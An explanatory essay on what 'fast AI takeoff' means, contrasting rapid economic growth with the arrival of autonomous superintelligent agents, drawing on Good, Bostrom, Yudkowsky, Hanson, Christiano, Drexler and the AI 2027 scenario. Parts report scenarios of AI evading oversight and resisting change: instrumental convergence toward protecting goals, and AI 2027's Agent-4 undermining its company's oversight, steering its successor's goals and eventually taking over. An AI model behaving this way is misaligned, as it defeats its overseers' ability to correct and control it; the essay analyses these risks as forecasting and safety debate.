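# Fast AI takeoff: a sudden speed-up of technology and the economy, or the arrival of autonomous superintelligent agents

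## Two meanings of fast takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability, or to a far greater effect on the world. A fast takeoff is a short one, but people use the phrase for two different predictions. The first is that within a few years technology and the economy will start to grow many times faster than they do now, and that the faster growth will last. This would be an economic phase shift, like the change from farming to industry but quicker. The second is that autonomous superintelligent agents will arrive. These are AI systems that are more capable than any human at nearly everything and pursue broad goals in the world without human direction.

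The older word "singularity" was just as loose. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the takeoff debate, lists meanings that range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tried to separate these meanings in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He distinguished three schools: "accelerating change", which holds that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up along smooth curves; the "intelligence explosion"; and a third, which holds that the future becomes unpredictable past some point.

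The distinction did not last, probably because the best-known story of an intelligence explosion contains both predictions. In that story, a machine becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, soon outthinks everyone, and then invents other new technologies. People who expect both effects to come from this one cause have little need for separate names. But some people accept only one of the predictions. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on his blog Overcoming Bias, granted that smarter machines may greatly raise economic growth. But he found it implausible that there would be a "local explosion", in which a single small project goes within weeks from losing to one ordinary human to taking over the world.

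### Growth as doubling time

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times, the time an economy or a capability takes to double at its current rate. For an annual growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). An economy that grows 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years and is 22 percent larger after ten. At 19 percent, it doubles in about 4 years and is almost six times as large after ten. At 100 percent, it doubles every year and is about a thousand times as large after ten.

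Growth in world output has sped up before. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of output has taken since the year 0, using estimates compiled by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first doubling took about 1,000 years. Later ones took 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, and the shortest, which ended in 1975, took 15. Since then, doublings have taken 20 years or more. The acceleration has stalled, at least for now. In an economic phase shift, it would resume at a pace with no modern precedent.

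In 2018, Christiano also proposed the test of takeoff that people now quote most. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because any four-year interval that included that year would contain a doubling anyway.

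Suppose that growth runs at 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent in successive years and then jumps to 100 percent. Output grows by a factor of 2.24 in the four years before the jump, so this is a slow takeoff. If growth instead runs at 3, 3, 3 and 10 percent before the same jump, output rises by only a fifth in those four years, and the takeoff is fast. "Slow" is a misleading word for the first path, because the world economy grows several times faster than today for years. Christiano's reasons for expecting a gradual rise are part of the view that the whole economy speeds up.

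Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied a general form of this test to estimates of past world output. He looked for times when output doubled in *n* years without having doubled earlier in 4*n* years or fewer, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though records for that older period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was not one of the cases, so even the largest economic change of modern times was a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense.

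A small difference in growth rate can also change the test's result. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses a toy economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. Human output stays fixed at 1 unit, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, since the total then goes from 2 units to 4. Four years earlier, AI produced 1/81 of a unit, so the total had risen from 1.01 to 2, just short of a doubling. Steady progress in AI therefore counts as a fast takeoff. If AI output instead grows by a factor of two and a half each year, the same arithmetic gives a slow takeoff by a wide margin.

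### Measuring by the clock, and other tests

Bostrom, a philosopher, had used a different measure in *Superintelligence* (2014). It was the time a machine takes to get from the intellectual ability of a representative human adult, equipped with the information and technical aids available in rich countries, to strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives his three durations: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These bands leave no obvious place for a takeoff of several weeks. Bostrom chose them for their practical consequences. Governments and other institutions can react to each development over decades, but not over hours.

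Bostrom defines takeoff by level of intelligence and Christiano by world output, and neither definition uses the other's measure. Matthew Barnett compiled the competing definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* after finding that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something he had not expected. The table lists six of them, including Tobias Baumann's, which measures the share of the economy that autonomous AI systems account for, and Barnett's own, which compares AI progress with its past trend.

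| Definition | Quantity measured | Quick or abrupt version |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, "foom" | One AI system's lead over the rest of the world | A single system soon exceeds the world's ability to control it |
| Hanson | Growth of the world economy, with many AI projects contributing | Output doubles within months |
| Bostrom | Clock time from human level to strong superintelligence | Minutes to days |
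| Christiano | Order in which doublings of world output occur | A one-year doubling with no earlier four-year doubling |
| Baumann | Share of economic activity due to autonomous AI systems | The share rises steeply |
| Barnett, "continuous takeoff" | Distance of AI progress from its past trend | AI jumps well above the trend |

The same history can be fast by one definition and slow by another. If AI reaches human level in 2030 and strong superintelligence in 2033 while companies hardly use it, and world output then doubles during 2034, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate and Christiano would call it fast. If AI systems below human level instead help world output to double between 2030 and 2034, and a human-level system appears in 2035 and becomes strongly superintelligent three days later, Bostrom would call the takeoff fast, and Christiano would call it slow whatever output does next.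 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes less extreme versions of both histories. In one, an intelligence explosion happens inside AI laboratories before much of the economy uses the results. In the other, modest improvements in AI spread so quickly that they transform the economy.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, how quickly AI improves around human level, from impact takeoff, how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows. Impact takeoff depends much more on people's decisions to deploy AI and on bottlenecks, the inputs or tasks that limit overall progress however much the others improve. Davidson's main measure of takeoff speed, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks,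 weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This measures capabilities takeoff because an AI system able to do a job counts even if nobody has used it for that job yet.

Economists would describe the link between capability and impact with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. If the elasticity of world output with respect to AI labour is 0.1, then 10 percent more AI labour raises output by about 1 percent, and ten times as much raises it by about 26 percent, because 10 to the power 0.1 is 1.26. At that elasticity, an explosion in AI labour would produce only a moderate economic boom. The elasticity might not stay at 0.1 as AI learns to do more kinds of work, and a good part of the dispute over growth is about whether it would.

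Output also doesn't fully measure an economic phase shift, which includes changes in technology. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to look at progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average human pace of the last 20 years, would fit into one calendar year. On the fast view she sketches, physical technology barely moves for some months while AI improves its own software, and then centuries of progress follow within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical work it depends on, such as making hardware, so the same transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks of AI expect no takeoff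 at all, and think AI will only speed up research somewhat or keep it from stagnating.

### What makes an AI system an agent

Like "takeoff", the word "agent" covers very different things, from a program that books flights to a machine that might run the world. These systems differ in how long they act without direction, how broad their goals are, and how capable they are.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers a finer scheme, which grades systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the power to change the surroundings), the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and generality. A system can score high on one property and low on another, so a single scale of "agency" would not rank the following systems sensibly. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy, since it drives without a human at the wheel, but 2 for generality, since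 driving is all it does. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022, scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality.

An ordinary chatbot acts for the length of one reply and then waits. Its goal is to answer the request. It can be highly capable in many subjects, but it is a tool because a person decides what to do with each answer.

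A coding agent of 2026 has more of the first property. An engineer gives it a bug to fix, and it reads the code, makes changes, runs tests and tries again, sometimes for hours. It may work through dozens of smaller goals along the way, but the engineer sets the overall goal, which ends when the job does. The agent is very good at software and less reliable at many other things. This kind of system is a task agent, which carries out an assignment over many steps without a person directing each one.

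The superintelligence of the classic scenarios is extreme on all three counts. It acts for as long as its goals require, possibly indefinitely. Its goals concern the world at large, so almost any resource or institution could matter to them. It also surpasses every human at nearly everything, including science, strategy and persuasion.

Greater ability alone would not turn the coding agent into this machine. A system could outdo every human chemist and still stop after answering each question. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that developers can change a system's profile without changing the underlying model, by adding tools that let it act on its surroundings and memory that lets it carry a plan across time. An extremely able tool might therefore need only modest additional software to become an autonomous agent.

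### Four combinations

With the terms fixed, each prediction can be true or false, which gives four possible futures.

In the familiar story, both kinds of fast takeoff happen. A company's AI systems take over its research and design better successors, until one of them outperforms every human at nearly everything. It decides for itself what to do, founds firms, designs robots that build more robots, and directs them around the clock. World output, which used to take decades to double, doubles every year.

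An economic phase shift could also happen without any such agent. For example, ten thousand specialised AI services could speed up research and production so much that output doubles in four years, and later in one. One service might propose catalysts, another lay out factories, and a third write software for warehouse robots. Each would stop when its job was done, and people would choose the next job. In the engineer Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, superintelligent ability is similarly spread across many task-focused systems, with no single agent in charge. According to Barnett, Hanson expects rapid growth to come instead from whole brain emulations, which are software copies of human minds, and argues that the economy could then double within months. These copies would act on their own, but the idea doesn't require any of them to be more capable than the person it copies.

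The reverse case is an autonomous superintelligent agent in an economy that grows as usual. Suppose that a laboratory builds one and the government confines it to a single secure site, where it directs its own broad programme of research in pure mathematics. It could outdo any human at nearly anything, but it has no effect on production, and world output grows by 3 percent that year and the next. An unconfined agent might also seize control before its abilities show up in economic statistics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a path of this kind, based on Yudkowsky's expectation of ordinary growth followed by sudden extinction, in which world output drops to zero in 2031. It is an open question whether output is a useful measure of takeoff in such a case.

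In the remaining future, neither prediction comes true. Hospitals, banks and builders adopt good AI tools over several decades, each at the speed its regulations and habits allow, and the tools do not become autonomous agents. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* also estimates growth in a future like this one. It starts from a historical trend of 2.07 percent a year and adds a boost from AI of about 0.12 percentage points, taken from a study by the economist Daron Acemoglu. This would shorten the doubling time of world output from about 34 years to about 32. *AGI is not a milestone* defends the related position that no threshold of capability has special significance, that artificial general intelligence would have no immediate impact on the world, and that even a long-run transformation of the economy is uncertain.

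These futures are all logically possible, so the two predictions are logically independent. Barnett makes the same point about what he calls "no takeoff", the view that economic growth never reaches a very high rate, perhaps 30 percent a year. He notes that superintelligent computers could still eventually arrive if that view is correct.

Two events can be logically independent, meaning that either can happen without the other, and still have a strong causal link. An awning can keep a street dry in the rain, and a burst pipe can soak it on a dry day, but rain is still the usual reason that streets are wet. Similarly, an autonomous superintelligent agent might be the most likely cause of an economic phase shift, or rapid growth might pay for the computers on which someone builds the agent.

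A forecaster can think the two events are closely linked and still treat them as distinct. Suppose she gives autonomous superintelligent agents a 30 percent chance of appearing, and thinks a phase shift is 80 percent likely if they do and 10 percent likely if they don't. Her chance of a phase shift is then 31 percent, almost the same as her chance of agents, even though she gives a 6 percent chance to agents without a phase shift and a 7 percent chance to a phase shift without agents. She would raise the 10 percent, perhaps a long way, if she thought ordinary AI tools were enough to transform the economy, and lower the 80 percent if she thought factories, regulators and slow experiments would hold back even a superintelligence.

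## The view that a superintelligent agent comes first and causes the change

In the oldest account of fast takeoff, a superintelligent agent arrives first, and its actions then change technology and the economy. The statistician I. J. Good published the core of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

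The argument leaves a lot open. Each new machine might be only slightly better than the one before, or take far longer to design. Nothing in the argument gives the machine goals, or keeps the improvements in one place. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, both tried to fill these gaps. Their combined case rests on five premises:

1. A machine can surpass people at designing machines.
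2. Each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder.
3. Small changes in design can bring large jumps in ability.
4. Such ability comes in a system that pursues goals.
5. That system pulls ahead of everyone else.

If all five hold, one agent ends up with more power to change the world than everyone else combined, and the future of the economy depends on that agent's goals. Yudkowsky distinguished this from a general economic speed-up, such as the one Hanson expects from brain emulations.

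### Machines that design machines

The main evidence that a machine could design things better than people can is that natural selection produced people through random mutation, recombination and selection, without foresight or any model of the world. Yudkowsky concludes that designing a mind as capable as a human one can't, in principle, require a very sophisticated designer. The human brain also doesn't seem to be the upper limit of intelligence. People write computer programs with brains that evolved mostly for dealing with other people, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

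But natural selection made up for its crudeness by searching through an enormous number of organisms. Yudkowsky cites an estimate of between 10^30 and 10^40, far more designs than any AI project could test. Good's argument also starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it leaves out the hardest step, which is building that machine.

Yudkowsky answers that the process could start much earlier. He sets the upper limit for the starting point at an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that studies computer science faster, and along more lines at once, than any earlier AI designer. He argues that if that system couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess for the starting point is significantly below this level, but far above a program that only optimises other programs.

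A system might start an intelligence explosion with only the narrow capabilities needed to improve AI algorithms. It could be excellent at computer science but very bad at persuading people. The agent that outdoes humans at nearly everything would then result from the explosion rather than trigger it.

### Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

Bostrom expressed this question as a ratio:

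rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so the effort grows with the system's ability. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how recalcitrance changes.

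Suppose, for example, that the system's ability, *I*, is 1 at the crossover and that the system does all the design work from then on, so optimization power also equals *I*. If recalcitrance, *R*, also starts at 1, ability initially grows at a rate of 1 unit a year.

If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to ability (*R* = 1/*I*), the rate of change is *I*², and ability after *t* years is 1/(1 − *t*). If recalcitrance instead rises with the square of ability (*R* = *I*²), the rate of change is 1/*I*, and ability after *t* years is √(1 + 2*t*). The table shows how long the system takes to reach various multiples of its starting ability, with constant recalcitrance for comparison.

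| Recalcitrance | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (*R* = 1/*I*) | 6 months | 9 months | 10.5 months | 11.25 months |
| Constant (*R* = 1) | 8 months | 17 months | 25 months | 33 months |
| Rises (*R* = *I*²) | 18 months | 7.5 years | 31.5 years | 127.5 years |

When recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinite ability after a year. Physical limits would stop a real machine before then, but possibly only after it had far surpassed human ability. When recalcitrance rises with the square of ability, each doubling takes four times as long as the last. The machine keeps improving itself, but too slowly to count as an explosion.

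The equation does not determine which row is right, because recalcitrance is whatever makes the two sides match, and intelligence has no agreed unit. Bostrom had practical reasons for expecting low recalcitrance near human level. A system that could read well might quickly absorb the contents of the internet. If developers found the right software late, when computing power was already plentiful, they could also immediately run it on far more hardware. The gain from reading the internet is probably no longer still to come, because developers now train language models on much of it long before the models can match human researchers.

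Yudkowsky relied more on human evolution. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve, each step in the human lineage should have taken far longer than the last. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this argument is very oversimplified. Natural selection also applied fairly steady pressure from outside, whereas a self-improving AI would get better at improving itself as it became more capable. He therefore expects any such system either to stall without outside help or to improve rapidly, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

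The evidence from computer science is less encouraging for rapid self-improvement. The computing power a chess program needs grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead it searches, while its rating rises roughly in line with that number. If AI research works the same way, gains from self-improvement soon level off. Suppose that the return on effort is the base-2 logarithm of the effort invested. A system that invests 1,000 units gets back 9.97. If it then invests all 1,009.97 units, it gets back 9.98.

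Technology can improve at a steady pace even as further improvement gets harder. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* discusses the "experience curve", the tendency of unit costs to fall as an industry's total past production grows. In a range of industries with exponentially falling costs, production doubled in less time than costs took to halve. So computing may have become cheaper at a steady pace only because people put ever more work into it.

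A defender can accept much of this, because a self-improving system also puts ever more work into the problem, and it can reinvest quickly. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100-fold in one year with one that returns 0.1 percent in one hour. If compounded hourly for a year, the second multiplies the original about 6,300 times. He therefore expects an AI to work first on its own code, or on computing power it can rent, rather than wait years for new chip factories.

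The first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, illustrates the same point. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because it depended on the small share of neutrons that fission releases after a delay. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers this as a simple example of feedback, not as evidence about minds.

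His evidence about minds is thin because it comes from a single lineage and concerns what was hard for natural selection, which may differ from what is hard for engineers. Measurements of how AI affects the pace of AI research are a better guide to the strength of the feedback, but they did not exist in 2013.

### Small changes and large jumps

Humans and chimpanzees share the vast majority of their neural architecture, and a human brain is only about four times as large, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference comes from better algorithms, since evolution could have enlarged an ape's brain fairly quickly if size were all that mattered. On this view, a developer might make a modest change to a minor AI system and get one that transforms the world.

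A rival explanation is that humans crossed a threshold just once, when they became able to pass on knowledge. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not build a spacecraft either. If culture accounts for most of the gap, AI systems that learn from human writing have already gained that advantage, and there is little reason to expect another jump of the same size. Christiano, who debated the point with Yudkowsky in 2021, also expects developers to find weaker versions of any valuable ability before the strong version.

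However, AI could still make one-time gains of its own. Farming, science and computers made people far more productive, but Yudkowsky points out that people could never use that productivity to speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms in their brains. An AI could do the equivalent, and it could also copy itself.

The argument probably needs this premise least. Recent progress in language models has come largely from more computing power, more data and many refinements, not from one decisive insight. But a thousand small improvements in a month would still look like a jump to anyone outside the project.

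### From ability to goals

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, where optimization means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. The chess computer Deep Blue could do this only in chess, while a superintelligence could do it in nearly any domain. Two theses, which Bostrom also defends, explain why this ability could be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that most goals give an agent reason to acquire resources, become more capable and protect its existing goals from change.

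An agent with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself and to get around whatever is slowing it down, which could make takeoff faster. A uranium pile doesn't push the control rods back out, as Yudkowsky puts it, but an AI might find a way to do the equivalent.

To show that intelligence and goals can combine freely, Yudkowsky imagines a system that can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips. Connecting its answers to motors would create an agent that makes paperclips, very effectively if the answers are good. But the example also supports the opposite view, because the system has the same knowledge before anyone connects the motors, yet pursues no goal. Superhuman ability could therefore stay in tools, or in task-focused services like those in Drexler's model.

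In a scenario Yudkowsky sketched in 2013, a self-improving AI becomes able to predict the structures of proteins, sends DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular machinery. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single protein structures without being an agent of this kind. It was a specialised program with no broad goals, and people decided what to do with its predictions.

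The best reply is that someone will let AI tools act on their own. A company that wants research to continue overnight has good reason to let its systems choose the next experiment. Bostrom adds that even a tool could be dangerous if it searched powerfully enough for solutions, because the search might start to plan as an agent does. These are good reasons to expect agents in a world with very capable AI, but weaker reasons to expect the agent to come first, since tools might have transformed technology before anyone hands over control.

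### One project or many

Bostrom calls a lead in technology and other resources a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. An agent with such a lead could set up a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. The leading project's chance of gaining this advantage depends on how far behind its rivals are and how long the takeoff lasts. If the takeoff lasts for days, the leader may finish it before a rival only a few months behind has started. If it lasts for decades, many projects will probably go through it at the same time.

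The growth formulas above show how much this depends on recalcitrance. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one month apart. If recalcitrance is constant, the leader's system stays about 9 percent more capable than its rival. If recalcitrance rises with the square of ability, the difference shrinks to about half a percent after seven and a half years. In the runaway case, the leader is twice as capable as its rival after 11 months and 11 times as capable less than four weeks later.

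Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and a central issue was whether the gains would stay in one project. Hanson argued from economic history that farming and industry each made growth much faster, but no tribe or firm kept all the benefits, because ideas and tools spread and people traded. He expected the same with AI, and thought a project would gain more from buying, selling and copying improvements than from anything it could invent by itself. A whole economy of AI systems might therefore grow very fast without any single part growing far faster than the rest.

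Yudkowsky accepted that knowledge usually spreads, which is why poorer countries can catch up by importing it. But he argued that it spreads only where there is a channel. Genetic improvements in early humans never reached chimpanzees, which fell further behind. AI projects might be just as isolated if they used incompatible designs and kept their best methods secret.

Yudkowsky also thought that very high returns would outweigh every other factor. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would make the same discovery in those five seconds, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it. He calls this case too extreme to be plausible. With smaller returns, the outcome depends on how many projects there are, how similar they are and how much they share.

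By 2013, Yudkowsky still leaned towards a single project but had moved some way towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and he no longer considered a takeoff across many projects completely unthinkable. He added that such a takeoff might still leave people out, because AI systems could trade improved algorithms but nobody could install those algorithms in a human brain.

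### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give the best-known recent version of this view in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to speed up its own research. They aimed for predictive accuracy and thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

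In late 2025, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, an internal system that is especially good at helping with AI research. During 2027, its successors become better than any human at coding and then at AI research as a whole, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. This part of the story depends on many copies of task agents working on long research assignments at once, but the agents don't need goals of their own.

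Agent-4 has learned goals other than the ones the company intended. It undermines the company's oversight and starts to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve those goals. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4 despite the warning signs, and AI eventually takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, the company replaces Agent-4 with systems that people can monitor more easily, and the resulting superintelligence answers to a small committee.

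In the scenario, most of the change in 2027 takes place inside the AI companies, and the great expansion of robots and factories begins in 2028, directed by superintelligent systems. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, explains that misaligned AI could move against people from 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. So even in this scenario, superintelligence comes first, then rapid economic change, then the final loss of human control. The slowdown ending includes a similar industrial boom, so rapid growth in the scenario depends on superintelligent labour and can happen without an AI rebellion.

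In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, the AI Futures Project estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the pace its story had predicted, and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. The leading systems solved 74.5 percent of problems on a coding test by mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent, but OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. By August, the estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had risen to between 70 and 90 percent of the predicted pace.

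In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI progress at the company Anthropic in November was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, a level the scenario reaches five months later. They did not regrade the scenario's other predictions, but they now expect an AI researcher better than any human to arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

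Their calculation relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, sent researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, but the company redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Other commentators are more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than the scenario projected, and that the gap is widening. At Anthropic, most of the acceleration still comes from researchers who use AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), although METR saw signs that fully autonomous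 work would soon matter more.

The race between companies has also been closer than AI 2027 predicted. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, but in February the AI Futures Project put the real lead among top American companies at no more than two months. This fits Hanson's picture of many projects advancing together. But METR reports that Anthropic made its redactions to avoid helping other developers, the kind of secrecy Yudkowsky expected. In the runaway case above, a two-month lead would make the front-runner's system three times as capable as its rival's after 11 months, and the gap would keep growing. With constant recalcitrance, the advantage from the same lead would stay at 18 percent.

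## The view that AI technology improves itself with no agent in charge

The task agents that speed up research in the first half of *AI 2027* don't need goals of their own. Eric Drexler thinks a process like this could continue all the way to superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he accepts Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. But he thinks the argument doesn't need the usual picture, in which one machine rewrites itself and then acts on the world. In his model, research improves AI technology as a whole, and no single system has to improve itself.

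Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services. A service does a particular task within limits on time and resources, such as translating a book or driving a passenger home. Making as much money as possible, by any means and for ever, is not a service because it has no such limits. Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, partly as an alternative to the superintelligent agent in Bostrom's book.

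### How tasks add up to an intelligence explosion

The argument starts from an assumption most people in this debate share, that AI will eventually be able to do any task people can do. AI research consists of such tasks, so AI will eventually be able to do all of it, and developers can hand over the tasks one at a time. Drexler mentions devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires a worker who can do everything.

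By 2017, researchers already had programs that searched for better designs for neural networks and better ways to train them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that preceded the report, Drexler (2018) recalled that a senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network learns, would need human judgment. A DeepMind paper then showed how a program could do this laborious task better than people. People still had to define the range of designs the search programs explored, and Drexler expected fundamental new ideas to depend on human insight for some time.

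Even partial automation can make research accelerate. Suppose a round of research consists of ten tasks, each task takes people ten days, and each round produces a tool that does one more task almost instantly. The first round takes 100 days, the second 90 and the tenth only 10. The first five rounds take 400 days and the next five take 150, although researchers automate just one task per round and no tool alters itself.

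The example assumes that every round is equally productive. If good ideas get harder to find, later rounds might bring smaller improvements, and the feedback could weaken just as it does for a single machine when recalcitrance rises. So the feedback could be strong or weak whether or not an agent is in charge.

The services become general because their tasks include making new services. If no system can do a particular job, the existing ones can build one that can. The collection as a whole can therefore do any task, although no single system can. Drexler chose "comprehensive" to convey the same breadth as "general" in "artificial general intelligence", without suggesting an agent.

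He also distinguishes learning from competence. People call someone intelligent for learning quickly, as a child does, or for solving hard problems, as an expert does. In humans the two abilities usually go together, but AI developers can train a system and then release a fixed version. For example, a manufacturer of self-driving cars can pool the experience of its whole fleet, train a better driving system centrally and send it to every car, so that no car has to learn from its own trips.

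A system can also have great knowledge without having broad goals. A superhuman translator might need to know more history, chemistry and psychology than any person does, but it would still only translate text. Drexler adds that developers who optimise a system for quality and efficiency will remove effort that doesn't help with its task, leaving its components no spare capacity to think about world domination.

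That argument is weaker for systems that plan as they work. In his summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah (2019) points out that even after training, a system could plan while it runs if it has access to an external memory. Efficiency alone wouldn't prevent this if planning helped with the task.

### One request from start to finish

Drexler lists the jobs involved in creating a service, from interpreting the request to upgrading the finished product. For example, the request might come from a water company that wants to know which of its pipes are likely to burst next.

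One system turns this wish into a specification. It asks how many pipes the company can replace each month, and whether missing a burst would cost more than digging up a sound pipe. A data system then collects repair records, soil maps and pipe ages. A design system searches a library of existing components and proposes two models, one that is quick to train and one that is slower to train but more accurate. A training system trains both on the records up to 2024.

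A separate testing system, perhaps from another supplier, compares the models' predictions with the bursts that occurred in 2025. Both models do badly on plastic pipes because the company has few records of them, so the data system gets more from a neighbouring company and the training system retrains both models. When the new versions pass, an engineer reads the results, decides that the cheap model is good enough, and approves it. The model ranks the pipes every Monday and does nothing else. A monitoring system compares its rankings with later bursts so that the next version can correct its errors.

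No system in this chain changed itself, and none needed a goal beyond its own step. The recursive improvement happens in the shared library of methods that all the systems draw on. If the training system finds a method that halves the time it takes to train such models, the method goes into the library, and developers can use it to build the next design or training system.

A single agent could take the same request and deliver the same model. Drexler argues that it would still have to do all these jobs internally, so combining them in one agent wouldn't make them simpler. Combining them would also remove the points at which a person or a rival system could check the work.

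### Agents that arrive late

Drexler accepts agents and expects services to include many with limited tasks. He counts a self-driving car as an agent because it plans and acts. But he doubts the need for a general agent that keeps modifying itself and pursues open-ended goals.

People usually give two reasons for expecting someone to build an autonomous superintelligent agent. One is that AI able to improve itself would become such an agent, but the research process above improves AI without one. The other is that the agent would be too valuable not to build. Drexler replies that customers want specific tasks done, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that services could do all of them. This seems right for most customers. But an investor who wants more money, and doesn't care how a system earns it, might pay for the open-endedness that Drexler thinks people can do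 without.

He also expects services to come first because, even in the classic scenarios, a machine becomes good at improving algorithms before it becomes good enough at strategy and persuasion to seize control. Its developers would therefore have excellent tools for building AI before they faced a dangerous agent, and could use them to build services of every kind, including security and strategic advice. A superintelligent agent that appeared later would not be the only superintelligence, and the defenders might have far more computers, information and equipment than it had.

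Drexler doesn't think this makes the world safe. Services that can build any AI system can also build a superintelligent agent with dangerous goals. Since so many people want to create artificial general intelligence, he thinks someone probably will unless others actively prevent it. Criminals and hostile armies could use services too, and companies could use them to make addictive and harmful products. Connected services might also start to behave like an agent although nobody designed them to, and Drexler admits that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents.

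Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, doubted that defenders would have time to prepare, because someone could assemble an agent from services as soon as the services were good enough. They might connect a system that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Shah thought Drexler wouldn't call this a superintelligent agent in the dangerous sense, because nobody would have trained the whole system to pursue one long-term goal and people could inspect its plans before it acted. But Dai was imagining a builder in a hurry who skips the inspection.

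Shah shared Drexler's intuition that long-term planning is harder to build than other services, but he couldn't fully explain why. He agreed with Dai that this was a crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. Drexler gives good reasons to think services could come before agents, but much weaker reasons to think the gap would be long.

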